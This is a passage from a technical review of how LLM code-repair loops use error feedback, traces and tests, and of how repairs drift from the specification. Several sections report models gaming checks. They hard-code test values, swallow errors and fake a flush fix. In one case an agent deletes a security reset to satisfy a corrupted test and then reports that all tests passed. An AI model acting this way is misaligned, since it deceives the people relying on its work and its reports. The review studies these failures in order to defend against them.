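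Rates like these depend on what lies behind the first error. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 programs with compile or runtime errors, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust for programming-contest problems. For part of this collection, the models had received error feedback and up to two more tries. Feedback removed most compile errors, but the repaired programs usually still failed their tests:

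| Compile error | Error remains (%) | Error gone, tests fail (%) | All tests pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6 | 68.0 | 12.4 |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6 | 71.0 | 5.3 |
| Undeclared function | 13.7 | 78.4 | 7.9 |
| Incompatible types | 33.7 | 58.5 | 7.8 |

A missing import is the same kind of mistake as an undefined name in Python, yet only 12.4% of the programs with missing imports ended up correct. Contest problems are harder than HumanEval's, and most of the models were small. Once the compiler accepted a program, the tests could run for the first time and show that the algorithm was wrong. A loop that counts a repair as successful whenever the original error disappears would have reported success on about 80% of the missing imports.

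Runtime errors appear harder to fix in the same study. Depending on the error type, 62% to 75% of programs still crashed or failed to compile after feedback, and 4% to 10% passed every test. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted a program as partly fixed if a crash replaced its compile error, but as not fixed if one crash replaced another.

In *QuanBench+*, Slim, Hamieh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in code for quantum computers. They gave twelve models 42 tasks in each of three software libraries, with up to five repairs per task. The number of failed tasks fell from 977 to 665 after repair. Failures from calls to nonexistent methods fell from about 115 (11.8% of failures) to about 25 (3.8%). Wrong answers fell only from about 456 to about 355, so their share of the remaining failures grew to 53.4%. The repair prompt for a wrong answer contained the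 task and the faulty program but no expected or actual output, which probably made these errors harder to fix.

### How much a failure reveals about the fault

Adnan and Kuhn attribute the gap between crashes and assertion failures to how much each reveals about the faulty line. A fault becomes visible in three steps: the faulty line runs, it corrupts a value, and the corrupted value reaches the output. Python usually reports a crash at the second step, close to the fault. An assertion failure appears only after the third, so its trace shows only the line of the test.

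They then measure the difference in bits. Let $L$ be the faulty line, one of $n$ lines in the program. If all lines are equally likely, finding $L$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. A program of 32 lines needs 5 bits. The mutual information between the fault and some feedback $o$ is the number of bits by which that feedback reduces the uncertainty on average:

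$$I(L;o) = H(L) - H(L \mid o)$$

Here $H(L)$ is the uncertainty before the feedback and $H(L \mid o)$ the uncertainty that remains after it.

A loop can return three kinds of feedback on a wrong answer. The verdict $b$ is pass or fail, the output $y$ is the value that the program returned, and the execution trace $\tau$ is the record of every variable along the way. For a fixed test, the trace determines the output, and the output determines the verdict. Computing one from another can discard information about the fault but can't add any, so

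$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau)$$

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and usually far less. If 1,000 edits are equally likely to be the right one, the uncertainty is about 10 bits, and seeing one edit fail leaves 999 candidates, a reduction of only about 0.0014 bits. When a loop returns only "a hidden test failed", repair therefore depends almost entirely on the model's existing knowledge.

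An execution trace could also save the model from working out the values itself. If the model predicts each step of a program correctly 98% of the time, it gets 50 steps in a row right with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. With a trace, the model can look up each value and only has to judge whether it is plausible.

The inequality limits how much a trace can add, but a model may not be able to use what it adds. Adnan and Kuhn note that a long trace can distract a model from the part that matters. Their calculation also assumes that the fault is on one line. When a program uses the wrong algorithm, no single line is at fault, and the trace accurately records the steps of that algorithm.

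### Testing inline execution traces

Earlier evidence on execution traces was mixed. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) compared repair prompts with and without traces, and by Adnan and Kuhn's count, the prompts with traces did better in two of six configurations. The benefit shrank as the traces grew more complex.

Adnan and Kuhn therefore designed a compact format, which they call Breakpoint Debugging. The harness reruns the failing test under a tracer and writes the values into the program as comments, on the lines that produced them. For the wrong sales program, the result would look roughly like this:

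```python
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
    total = 0                  # total = 0
    for x in sales:            # x = 10, None, 20
        if x is None:
            continue           # reached on iteration 2, rest skipped
        total += x             # total = 10, 30
    return total / len(sales)
```

The total ends at 30, which is right for sales of 10 and 20, so only the last line can be at fault. The prompt also contains the failing input and the expected and actual output. To keep the comments short, the tracer shows the first four and last two values of any sequence longer than six, clips values over 40 characters, and limits the whole trace to 6,000 characters. The tracer annotates only assertion failures, and crashes get the ordinary trimmed error trace.

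Adnan and Kuhn tested the format on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first ran a PyCapsule-style loop that allowed each model one program and up to five repairs per task. They then took the tasks on which the loop had used up its repairs and ended with an assertion failure, and compared two ways of using six more model calls. One was a new loop, with a fresh first program and up to five repairs guided by traces. The other was six fresh programs with no feedback.

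The table pools the four models, so a task that two models failed counts twice. In the last column, the prompt contained a trace for every failing visible test instead of only the first.

| Benchmark | Tasks left unsolved | Solved by fresh programs | Solved with one trace | Solved with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.8%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
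| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

BigCodeBench tasks combine calls to common Python libraries, and all its tests were visible to the loop. Repair from one trace solved more of the leftover tasks there than fresh programs did for every model size. The lead grew with model size because fresh programs solved 26% of these tasks for the smallest model but only 16% for the largest, while repair from one trace solved between 27% and 33% at every size. On HumanEval, 40 tasks are too few to separate the methods. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems, some with hidden tests, fresh programs did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

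The abstract and conclusion of the paper give 26.7% for BigCodeBench, but the results table gives 29.5%. The paper compares both figures with the same 22.4% for fresh programs and defines no second measure that would explain the gap. The table is more reliable because its count of 299 out of 1,014 is 29.5% and its accuracy figures for the whole benchmark agree with that count, whereas 26.7% would mean about 271 tasks. The abstract also mentions five further generations, while the table lists six calls for fresh programs. One trace beats fresh programs by 4.3 points using the abstract's figure and by 7.1 using the table's.

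Some of that lead may not come from the traces. The new loop began with a fresh program, which alone solved 9.5% of the BigCodeBench tasks. The five trace-guided repairs therefore solved about another 20%, while five more fresh programs solved about 13%. The experiment didn't include a second run of the original loop, with a fresh first program and plain error messages. Such a run would also have solved some of these tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the trace from the effect of repairing a new first program. Across all of BigCodeBench, accuracy was 71.9% with the original loop, 76.8% after adding fresh programs and 78.4% after adding traces.

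The traces changed how the models edited their code. With plain error messages, 28% of repairs on BigCodeBench and 23% on HumanEval returned the program unchanged. With one trace, these rates fell to 8% and 6%. The share of repairs that made more tests pass rose from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench and from 12% to 24% on HumanEval.

Larger edits don't help when the idea behind the program is wrong. Hidden tests account for part of the poor result on LiveCodeBench, since the loop gets no traces from them. To check whether they were the whole reason, Adnan and Kuhn scored the same programs on the public tests alone. The original loop had passed these on 27.8% of the leftover tasks, and repair with one trace passed them on 28.5%. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that failures on contest problems come more often from a misread constraint or an unsuitable algorithm than from a coding slip, though they did not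 label the causes of individual failures.

On all three benchmarks, repair prompts that showed every failing test's trace solved fewer tasks in total than prompts that showed one, and used more tokens. One trace lengthened each call by 15% to 21%, and all traces by 50% to 70%. A format that makes each call $\rho$ times as long lowers total tokens only if it cuts the number of calls by more than $1 - 1/\rho$, which is 13% to 17% for one trace. One trace reduced total tokens by 3.9% on BigCodeBench and 16.0% on HumanEval, but raised them by 16.7% on LiveCodeBench. These figures overstate the savings because the tasks were selected from those on which the original loop had used all six calls, so any rerun that sometimes succeeds will use fewer.

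The experiment supports adding one error trace to the repair prompt when a visible test fails on ordinary library code. For hidden tests and contest problems, it supports using the model calls to generate new programs instead.

### TraceCoder

A larger system built on the same idea reports bigger gains. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, split each repair between three prompts to the same model, which they call agents:

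1. The instrumentation agent inserts print statements that log variables and branches, without changing the program's logic. The harness runs this version and records the log.
2. The analysis agent reads the specification, the log and a record of earlier failed repairs. It writes a repair plan and suggests where to put the next print statements.
3. The repair agent receives the specification, the program without print statements, the test failure and the plan, and writes the new program.

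The harness counts how many tests each version passes. If a repair lowers the count, the next repair starts from the best version so far, and the loop stops after several repairs without progress.

In the example, a function should return only the strictly positive numbers in a list but also returns zero. The assertion failure shows `[0, 1]` where the test expected `[1]`. The log shows that the condition `>= 0` was true for 0, so the program added 0 to the list. The analysis agent compares this with the word "strictly" in the specification and proposes replacing `>=` with `>`.

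Huang and colleagues compared TraceCoder with Self-Debugging and other methods, allowing each iterative method up to five repairs. BigCodeBench-Complete is a version of BigCodeBench with detailed function descriptions in its prompts, and ClassEval tasks require writing whole Python classes. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | BigCodeBench-Complete: Self-Debugging | BigCodeBench-Complete: TraceCoder | ClassEval: Self-Debugging | ClassEval: TraceCoder |
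|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1 | 89.0 | 61 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.4 | 88.3 | 61 | 78 |
| Qwen-Plus | 71.0 | 71.9 | 49 | 63 |

The two methods tied or nearly tied on HumanEval, at 96% to 99%. Qwen-Plus gained only one point on BigCodeBench-Complete, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench-Complete, TraceCoder solved 89.0% of tasks. Without its print statements it solved 78.5%, almost exactly Self-Debugging's score. Removing only the record of failed repairs lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points, and removing only the return to the best version lowered it by 4.5. The version without print statements still used an analysis agent designed to read a log, so the 10.5-point drop may slightly overstate how much the print statements help.

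This 10.5-point effect is consistent with Adnan and Kuhn's much smaller one because the two studies made different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared repair with traces against repair without them on every task whose first program failed, whereas Adnan and Kuhn compared traces against fresh programs on tasks still unsolved after five repairs.

Huang and colleagues also tested fresh programs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on ClassEval, six fresh programs per task solved 54% of the tasks and 15 solved 58%, while TraceCoder solved 82% with about as many tokens as the 15 programs. They report using deterministic model settings for reproducibility. If those settings also applied to the fresh programs, the programs would have been much alike, which would favour repair in this comparison.

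On ClassEval, TraceCoder used about 46,000 tokens per task, compared with 2,900 for a single program and 53,000 for Self-Debugging. Model-inserted print statements can also introduce faults, whereas an automatic tracer does not change the code. Huang and colleagues tested for this by instrumenting 382 correct programs, and all but one still passed their tests.

### Wording the instruction

The last part of the prompt is the cheapest to change. Arimbur compared three versions of it on HumanEval, with up to two repairs per problem:

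- The minimal version gives the error and asks for a corrected function.
- The explain-first version asks the model to explain the bug in one or two sentences and then fix it.
- The step-by-step version asks what the error shows, what its root cause is, and what the fix is, and only then for the code.

Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved by the first program, then the percentage solved after two repairs. Rate limits interrupted the minimal run for Llama 4 Scout.

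| Model | Minimal | Explain first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 → 75.6 | 65.9 → 76.2 | 65.9 → 77.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 → 87.8 | 82.9 → 93.9 | 84.1 → 96.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 78.0 → 87.2 | 79.3 → 89.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 → 91.5 | 88.4 → 94.5 | 89.6 → 97.0 |

Step-by-step prompts had the highest final scores for every model, but those scores overstate their lead. Because hosted models vary between runs, Llama 3.3 70B started three points higher in the step-by-step run than in the minimal one. Comparing the share of failed programs each prompt repaired removes most of this problem. Llama 3.3 70B fixed 20 of 26 failed programs with the step-by-step prompt, 18 of 28 with the explain-first prompt and 11 of 31 with the minimal one. Qwen3 32B fixed 12 of 17 with the step-by-step prompt and 6 of 20 with the minimal one. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 19 of 56 against 16 of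 56, a difference too small to mean much.

Arimbur ran each version once, but the main experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. There, the minimal prompt with two repair attempts fixed 13 of 28 failed programs for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 11 of 31 here. The gap between the minimal and step-by-step prompts is much larger than that difference. Dai and colleagues also found that, of the wordings they tried, prompts asking for structured reasoning gave the largest gains. Explanations added little in Self-Debugging, but there the model described its code line by line, while Arimbur's prompts asked for the cause of the error.

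Arimbur ran Qwen3 with its thinking mode off. The step-by-step prompt may help less with models that already reason before every answer. A code-only system prompt, like the one Arimbur used for first programs, would contradict the request for reasoning if a harness reused it for repairs. The sales prompt avoids this by asking for the analysis first and a single code block at the end, where the extractor can find it.

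## How repairs drift from the specification, and how to prevent it

Intent drift occurs when a repair removes the error but moves the program away from the specification. Because the program now runs without errors, the loop stops and returns a wrong program without warning.

### Three repairs of the same crash

The sales program crashed on `[10, None, 20]` because Python can't add `None` to a number. Each of these functions stops the crash:

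```python
# Leave missing entries out
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
    valid = [x for x in sales if x is not None]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)

# Count missing entries as zero
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
    return sum(x or 0 for x in sales) / len(sales)

# Catch every error
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
    try:
        return sum(sales) / len(sales)
    except Exception:
        return 0
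```

Their results differ as soon as a day is missing:

| Input | Specification requires | Leave out | Count as zero | Catch every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[10, 20]` | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| `[10, None, 20]` | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| `[None, None]` | an error | an error | 0 | 0 |

A loop without tests would accept any of the three repairs, since they all run without an error on the list that caused the crash. Counting the missing day as zero understates the mean by a third. Catching every error is worse, because the function returns 0 for any list with a missing entry and also hides unrelated faults, such as a sales figure stored as text. If the loop also ran the programs on `[None, None]`, it would send only the correct one back for repair.

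### Why a loop accepts a wrong repair

An error trace describes only a symptom. Many edits remove the symptom, and the shortest ones need no knowledge of the specification. For example, wrapping the failing line in `try` and `except` would stop almost any crash.

Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, write the feedback $z_t$ after attempt $t$ as

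$$z_t = \begin{cases} \text{error trace} & \text{if the run failed} \\ \emptyset & \text{if the run finished} \end{cases}$$

Runtime errors give reliable feedback while the program crashes, but that feedback stops once the program runs without crashing, whether or not it is correct. Tests can expose more failures, but their feedback also stops once all the visible tests pass.

A bad repair can also remove the evidence that a later repair needs. Suppose the loop does have the test that expects 15, and the model has just written the version that catches every error. The next failure report will be "expected 15, got 0", without the TypeError or the line that raised it, because the `except` block caught the exception. If the loop sends only the latest program and its error, the model has to work out why the function returns 0 without that information. It may instead add `if None in sales: return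 15`, which passes the test and is wrong for every other list with a missing day.

### Common forms of drift

Swallowed errors and invented defaults usually occur together, since a program that catches an error has to return something. In data analysis, the default is often a zero or an average in place of a missing value, and readers can't detect the substitution from the final figure.

Some repairs remove a feature along with the fault. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java method that should return a minimum fragment size but computed a maximum in two places. GPT-4o corrected one of these errors and deleted the block that contained the other. The tests passed because none depended on that block.

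Other repairs substitute data or methods. A program that can't load its input file may start generating sample data, and one that lacks a statistics package may run a simpler test than the user asked for. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a subtler substitution. In Django, a Python web framework, a bug meant that calling `flush()` on an output object had no effect, when it should have sent buffered text immediately. Qwen3-Coder 30B made every `write()` flush and left `flush()` itself broken.

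This repair passed the official test, which writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and checks that at least one flush reached the underlying stream. The flushes from the writes were enough to pass. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called `flush()`, nothing reached the stream. The repair also crashed on output objects that can write but not flush, although these had worked before. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired `flush()` correctly.

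A repair can also handle only the case in the failing test. In an example from *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024), the failing test used an attribute called `src`, and the patch handled only `src`. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a Java class that could not copy an empty data series. The developers rewrote the copying method, while the model added a special case for empty series and kept the faulty method for all others. Such overfitted patches made up 16.38% of the faulty repairs in that study.

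Finally, an agent with write access can change the tests. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers gave coding agents tests that contradicted the task. The agents commonly edited the tests or hard-coded the expected outputs, and seldom reported the contradiction. In one of the paper's own examples, the task asked the agent to preserve a security measure that resets a user's session identifier. The agent deleted the reset to satisfy a corrupted test and reported that all tests passed.

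### How often repairs drift

Ho and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from a real repair loop, though the code came from human developers. They collected 200 regression bugs, which are faults that a change introduced into working code, from Java and Python projects. GPT-4o tried to fix each bug either from a single prompt or in a conversation that returned test failures for further rounds. Ho and colleagues then judged which of the patches that passed the tests were correct. The figures below combine both languages. In the last two rows, the prompt also contained the code change that caused the bug.

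| Method | Passed the tests | Correct | Correct share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| Conversation | 89 | 24 | 27% |
| Single prompt, with the change | 76 | 28 | 37% |
| Conversation, with the change | 107 | 39 | 36% |

When the prompt left out the change that caused the bug, the conversation produced 29 more passing patches than the single prompt but only five more correct ones. Repeated repair against the tests therefore mostly added patches that passed but were wrong. Including the change helped more, probably because it indicated what the developers had been trying to do.

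Ho and colleagues examined 59 failures of the best setup, some of which had passed the tests. The model had misdiagnosed the bug in 26 (44.07%). In 14 (23.73%), the tests were too weak to reject a wrong patch, and seven (11.86%) were over-repairs, in which the model changed more than the bug required. These are shares of failures, so they don't give the rate of over-repair across all repairs. In one misdiagnosis, the test name `leftInputUnclosed` led the model to edit the line that closed the input, although the fault was in the line that closed the output.

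The share of passing patches that are wrong varies widely between studies. In *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair*, 30 of 210 passing patches (14%) were incorrect when compared with the developers' fixes. In the best setup of Ho and colleagues, 68 of 107 (64%) were incorrect. The studies used different bugs and tests, so neither rate can be assumed for another project.

Repair can also damage work that was already right. Vaccarino and colleagues had models translate logic, scheduling and planning problems into formal languages that a solver (a program that searches for a solution under stated constraints) can run. These translations resemble programs but aren't ordinary code, and each got only one round of repair. In the baseline method, a translation that failed to run went back to the model with the solver's error. If a translation ran, the same model reviewed it for mistakes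 and then rewrote it.

Across four models and five benchmarks, the baseline, which used the model's review, broke 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct translations (11.8%). The alternative replaced that review with fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects stated in the problem with the number declared in the translation, and kept a rewrite only if it reduced the number of issues found. It broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%).

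The difference came largely from false alarms. In the logic tasks with the two Claude models, the reviewing model flagged 90.6% of the correct translations as faulty, while the fixed checks flagged 42.6%. The rule for accepting rewrites then rejected 94.6% of those that would have broken a correct answer. An ordinary repair loop doesn't change a program that passes its tests, so it risks breaking a correct program only when something wrongly reports a failure, such as a mistaken test, a sandbox fault or a model acting as reviewer.

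Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured losses over longer sequences. Each turn asked for a new feature, such as input validation or caching, rather than a repair, and the code was still expected to pass the original tests. Six models went through eight turns on 542 short Python tasks. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks passed fewer of the original tests at the end than at the start. Every task got the same sequence of requests, so some of the loss may come from requests that didn't suit the task.

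Ma and colleagues classified 384 failures by hand. The largest group, 28.6%, consisted of new checks that rejected valid inputs, while only 16.4% came from forgetting or overwriting an earlier constraint. Five of the six models lost the most at the turns that asked for input validation or support for more input types. These failures are relevant to repair because a model that fixes a crash often adds the same kind of check. For the sales function, it might reject any list that contains `None`, which would stop the TypeError but break the specification.

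Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested how a wrong diagnosis affects code repair. They gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with the problem statement and a hint about the fault. The hint was either correct or a confident statement that pointed to the wrong place. Depending on the model, 68 to 187 problems passed with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one, and 9 to 34 did the reverse. Part of that gap comes from the help a correct hint gives, but the three open models also did worse with a wrong hint than with no hint. When asked separately, the models usually recognised the wrong hints as wrong.

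Jaiswal and colleagues also ran real repair loops on problems where the wrong hint had made the program worse. For up to five rounds, each model received the problem statement, its current program, a failing test and a new wrong hint. Few runs escaped the wrong hints, and the escape rate did not rise as failures accumulated. Most problems stayed unsolved even after five more rounds without hints. The recovery runs included only problems that had already gone badly, so some of that failure may reflect harder problems rather than damaged code.

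A repair loop can produce wrong hints, such as a mistaken explanation of the bug, a misleading test name or an incorrect expected value, and pass them to the next prompt as if they were facts. When a repair fails, the harness should drop the explanation that came with it or label it as a failed idea.

### Repeating the specification and fixing the output format

The only downside of including the specification word for word in every repair prompt is the extra tokens. Summarizing it is riskier, since a paraphrase such as "compute the mean and handle missing values" would allow all three sales repairs. Dai and colleagues found that repair success fell when they removed the docstring, which supports keeping the specification in the prompt. But they measured success by whether programs passed the tests, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop came from drift.

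Repeating the specification in each prompt does little on its own to prevent drift. Jaiswal and colleagues' models followed wrong hints even though every prompt included the problem statement. Ma and colleagues restated all earlier requirements at each turn. DeepSeek-V3's final score was 80.1% with this reminder and 75.8% without it, but the run with the reminder also started higher because the hosted model varies. From the first turn to the last, its score fell 11.1 points with the reminder and 11.8 without it. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell 40.3 points with the reminder and 44.5 without it.

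Emphatic wording can increase drift. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing their behaviour. The models changed the behaviour in about 19% of attempts when given a direct instruction, and in about 32% when given a longer prompt that presented the function as a contract with other software. The longer prompt may have done worse because it encouraged more elaborate rewrites.

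An explicit output format prevents a narrower kind of drift, in which the answer has the wrong shape, unit or type. Necula's benchmark needed such rules for its rankings and units. The format must also state the type if callers depend on it. Python treats `2 == 2.0` as true, so an ordinary test still passes when a whole number becomes a decimal. Reddy and colleagues found changes in 39.7% of attempts on the functions most likely to change behaviour in conversion when they compared both types and values, and in about 26.7% when they compared values alone.

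Strict formats can also cause tests to reject correct programs. The sales specification, for example, doesn't state whether the mean should be `15` or `15.0`, but a test might accept only one. The prompt has to contain every rule that the tests enforce.

### Tests from the specification

Each clause of the specification should have at least one test, with the expected result worked out from the specification and not from the program. For the sales function, the clause that a crash-driven loop is most likely to break is the required error:

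```python
def test_no_valid_entry():
    try:
        mean_daily_sales([None, None])
    except Exception:
        return
    raise AssertionError("expected an error: no valid entry exists")
```

This test rejects both the zero-counting repair and the repair that catches every error. It also keeps the loop from treating the required error as a crash.

The builder should hide some of the tests from the loop. For example, a repair that returns 15 whenever the list contains `None` passes the visible test on `[10, None, 20]` but fails a hidden test on `[4, None, None, 8]`, where the right answer is 6. The hidden result must never trigger another attempt, or the loop will gradually select programs that happen to pass. Hiding tests does leave the loop with less feedback. When only a few tests are available, it is reasonable to show one test for each clause of the specification and hide a second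 with different values.

The harness should also keep its own copy of the test files and restore them before each run, so that an agent's edits to them have no effect. The model can still break the run, because the tests execute the code it has just changed. In one of Gao's cases, a model repairing pytest, the Python testing tool, deleted the return value of a neighbouring function. Pytest itself used that function at start-up, so none of the four selected tests ran. Gao recorded the outcome as unknown instead of as a failed test, but a harness that counts only failures would have found none.

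If a locked test is wrong, the model can succeed only by violating the specification. The loop therefore needs another way to end, such as a status the model can return to report that a test contradicts the specification.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Many real tasks come without tests, but the model can be asked to write some. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works with four models from 2024. Each model wrote a program and ten tests for every problem. If the program failed any test, the model got the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, and then repaired the program. The study scored the final programs on separate, trusted tests.

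The table gives results in percent on HumanEval. A test suite counts as valid only if every expected output in it is right.

| Model | Valid test suites | First program correct | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 87.8 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.4 | 73.8 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.5 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 75.6 |

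Every model had fewer correct programs after repair than before. GPT-4o got 89.8% of expected outputs right, but a single wrong test among the ten is enough to send a correct program to repair. If mistakes were independent, all ten tests would be right only $0.898^{10}$, or 34%, of the time. The actual figure was 59.1%, which suggests that the mistakes cluster on the same problems, presumably those whose specification the model had misunderstood.

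On the harder, medium problems of LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 41.1% after one repair when the prompt contained only a pass or fail verdict. Most first programs for harder problems were wrong, so a program that failed a test was usually wrong even when the test was also wrong. On the easy problems, 89.3% of its first programs were correct, but its own tests rejected nearly two thirds of them. The verdict alone generally did less harm than the full details, which included the wrong expected output for the model to copy.

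Chen, Tao and colleagues got better results when they showed the model only an execution trace on its own test input, without the verdict or the expected output. Newer models write better tests, but the problem persists. In Tao, Peng and colleagues' experiment, tests from a second agent helped only when that agent ran on a stronger model.

Tests the model writes for itself are safest when used only for their inputs. Running the program on varied inputs can reveal crashes without the model having to guess the correct output, although someone still has to decide which crashes the specification requires. If the loop also uses the expected outputs, a person should first check them against the specification, which is quicker than reviewing the program.

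### Reviewing what each repair changed

A comparison of the program before and after a repair, called a diff, often reveals drift that the tests miss. Some warning signs are easy to detect automatically:

- a new `except` block that returns a value;
- a constant that also appears in a visible test;
- a deleted branch, function or parameter;
- an edit to a function that appears nowhere in the error trace.

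A warning alone shouldn't be grounds for rejecting a repair, because the right fix may need any of these changes. It can lead to a closer look or a further test of the affected clause. A reviewer can check a diff of a few lines much faster than a whole program, provided the repair prompt keeps the diff short by discouraging unrelated rewriting.

Another check is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs. A repair meant to fix a crash should normally leave outputs unchanged on inputs that already worked. This check takes little compute and catches dropped features, but all three sales repairs would pass it, since they give the same outputs on lists without missing entries.

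Ma and colleagues evaluated a stricter version. If a new program passed fewer tests than the previous one, the harness rejected it and asked for one retry from the last program that had passed. The final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, far more than with the reminders. Part of the gain comes from using the same tests to reject programs and to score them. The method averaged about one extra retry per task for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.3 for Llama.

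A model can also review the repair, but it often misses its own mistakes. Reddy and colleagues showed each model an original function and the model's own conversion, without revealing who had written it, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 conversions that had changed the behaviour. Several models caught all of their own changes, but one approved all of its own. In one answer, that model noted that Python 2 and Python 3 divide whole numbers differently, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged. Anyone relying on model review should first test the reviewer on programs with known faults.

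Agreement between independent repairs is another signal that a repair is correct. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* sampled ten patches for each bug and found that when five or more passed the tests, most of the passing patches were correct.

### When the wording of the specification is at fault

Sometimes the model misreads the specification, and returning the error to it doesn't correct the misreading. For such cases, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, used a second model to rewrite the problem statement. The coding model then wrote a new program from the rewritten statement.

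The rewriter revised the problem statement using one of two methods. In the error-based method, it saw the failure and clarified the parts of the statement that the failure concerned. In the rule-based method, it saw no error and applied a short list of wording rules, such as turning mathematical symbols into plain English and adding a short explanation after a technical term. An automated search had found these rules by testing variations on separate training problems. In both methods, the rewriter was not allowed to add constraints or examples.

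The full system tried the error-based method once, then the rule-based one if the new program failed. The table shows how many problems each approach fixed, out of those where the first program failed. LCB stands for LiveCodeBench, and APPS is a set of interview-style problems.

| Model and benchmark | First program failed | Fixed by ordinary repair | Fixed by wording rules | Fixed by the full system |
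|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, LCB | 194 | 9 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, APPS | 268 | 6 | 22 | 31 |
| Codestral 22B, LCB | 190 | 15 | 41 | 49 |
| Codestral 22B, APPS | 253 | 15 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, LCB | 72 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, APPS | 108 | 22 | 30 | 33 |

The full system wrote up to two new programs and ordinary repair wrote only one, so the last column overstates the full system's advantage. The wording rules also used one new program and still fixed more than ordinary repair in every row. But the experiment didn't compare them with a plain fresh attempt. All the models ran at temperature zero, where only a change of wording could lead to a different program, so the results don't separate the benefit of clearer wording from the benefit of a second try.

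Rewriting the request can also cause drift, because each rewrite can lose or alter a requirement. Akli and colleagues limited this by starting every round from the original statement and the latest error, rather than from the previous rewrite. As a further check, builders can score the final program on tests drawn from the original specification.

### When the tests contradict the specification

When the tests conflict with the specification, drift is unavoidable. Suppose a test for the sales function expects 10 on `[10, None, 20]` because whoever wrote it counted the missing day as zero, but the specification requires 15. No program can satisfy both, so a loop that repairs until the test passes will end with the wrong function.

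SpecGuard, the system that Biyani and Dvijotham built, looks for such conflicts before any coding begins. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the required behaviour as an executable Lean specification. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks whether the specified behaviour fails a test. The claim to prove is

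$$\neg \exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}(f) \land \mathrm{Test}(f)$$

which means that no function $f$ satisfies both the specification and the tests. In the sales case, $f$ would have to return both 15 and 10 for the same list.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of SWE-bench tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions, and compared SpecGuard with a model that simply judged whether each task was consistent. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are percentages of tasks:

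| Outcome | SpecGuard | Judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found (altered tests) | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Conflict missed (altered tests) | 8.1 | 39.8 |
| Inconclusive (altered tests) | 34.9 | 0 |
| False alarm (original tests) | 6.0 | 2.3 |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than the judging model, but it rarely labeled a task with a conflict as sound. It proved a conflict in Lean for 51.1% of the altered tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate of the four models tested, at 72.8%.

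A proof covers only the Lean versions of the specification and tests, which may misrepresent the originals. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 proofs by hand and found 52 faithful. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when conflicts are rare. If one task in twenty had a conflict, then at the rates in the table only about a third of SpecGuard's alarms would be genuine, and a little over half of the judging model's. Tasks flagged by either method should therefore go to a person instead of being discarded.

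SpecGuard reported nine of 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, eight of them with a proof. It handles only behaviour that can be stated as inputs and outputs, and it can take up to an hour per task. For short functions, a quicker check is to run the tests against a program that someone has verified by hand, or to compare them with the worked examples in the specification. Any test that fails either check needs correcting before the repair loop starts.

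## Repairing the failed program or generating a new one

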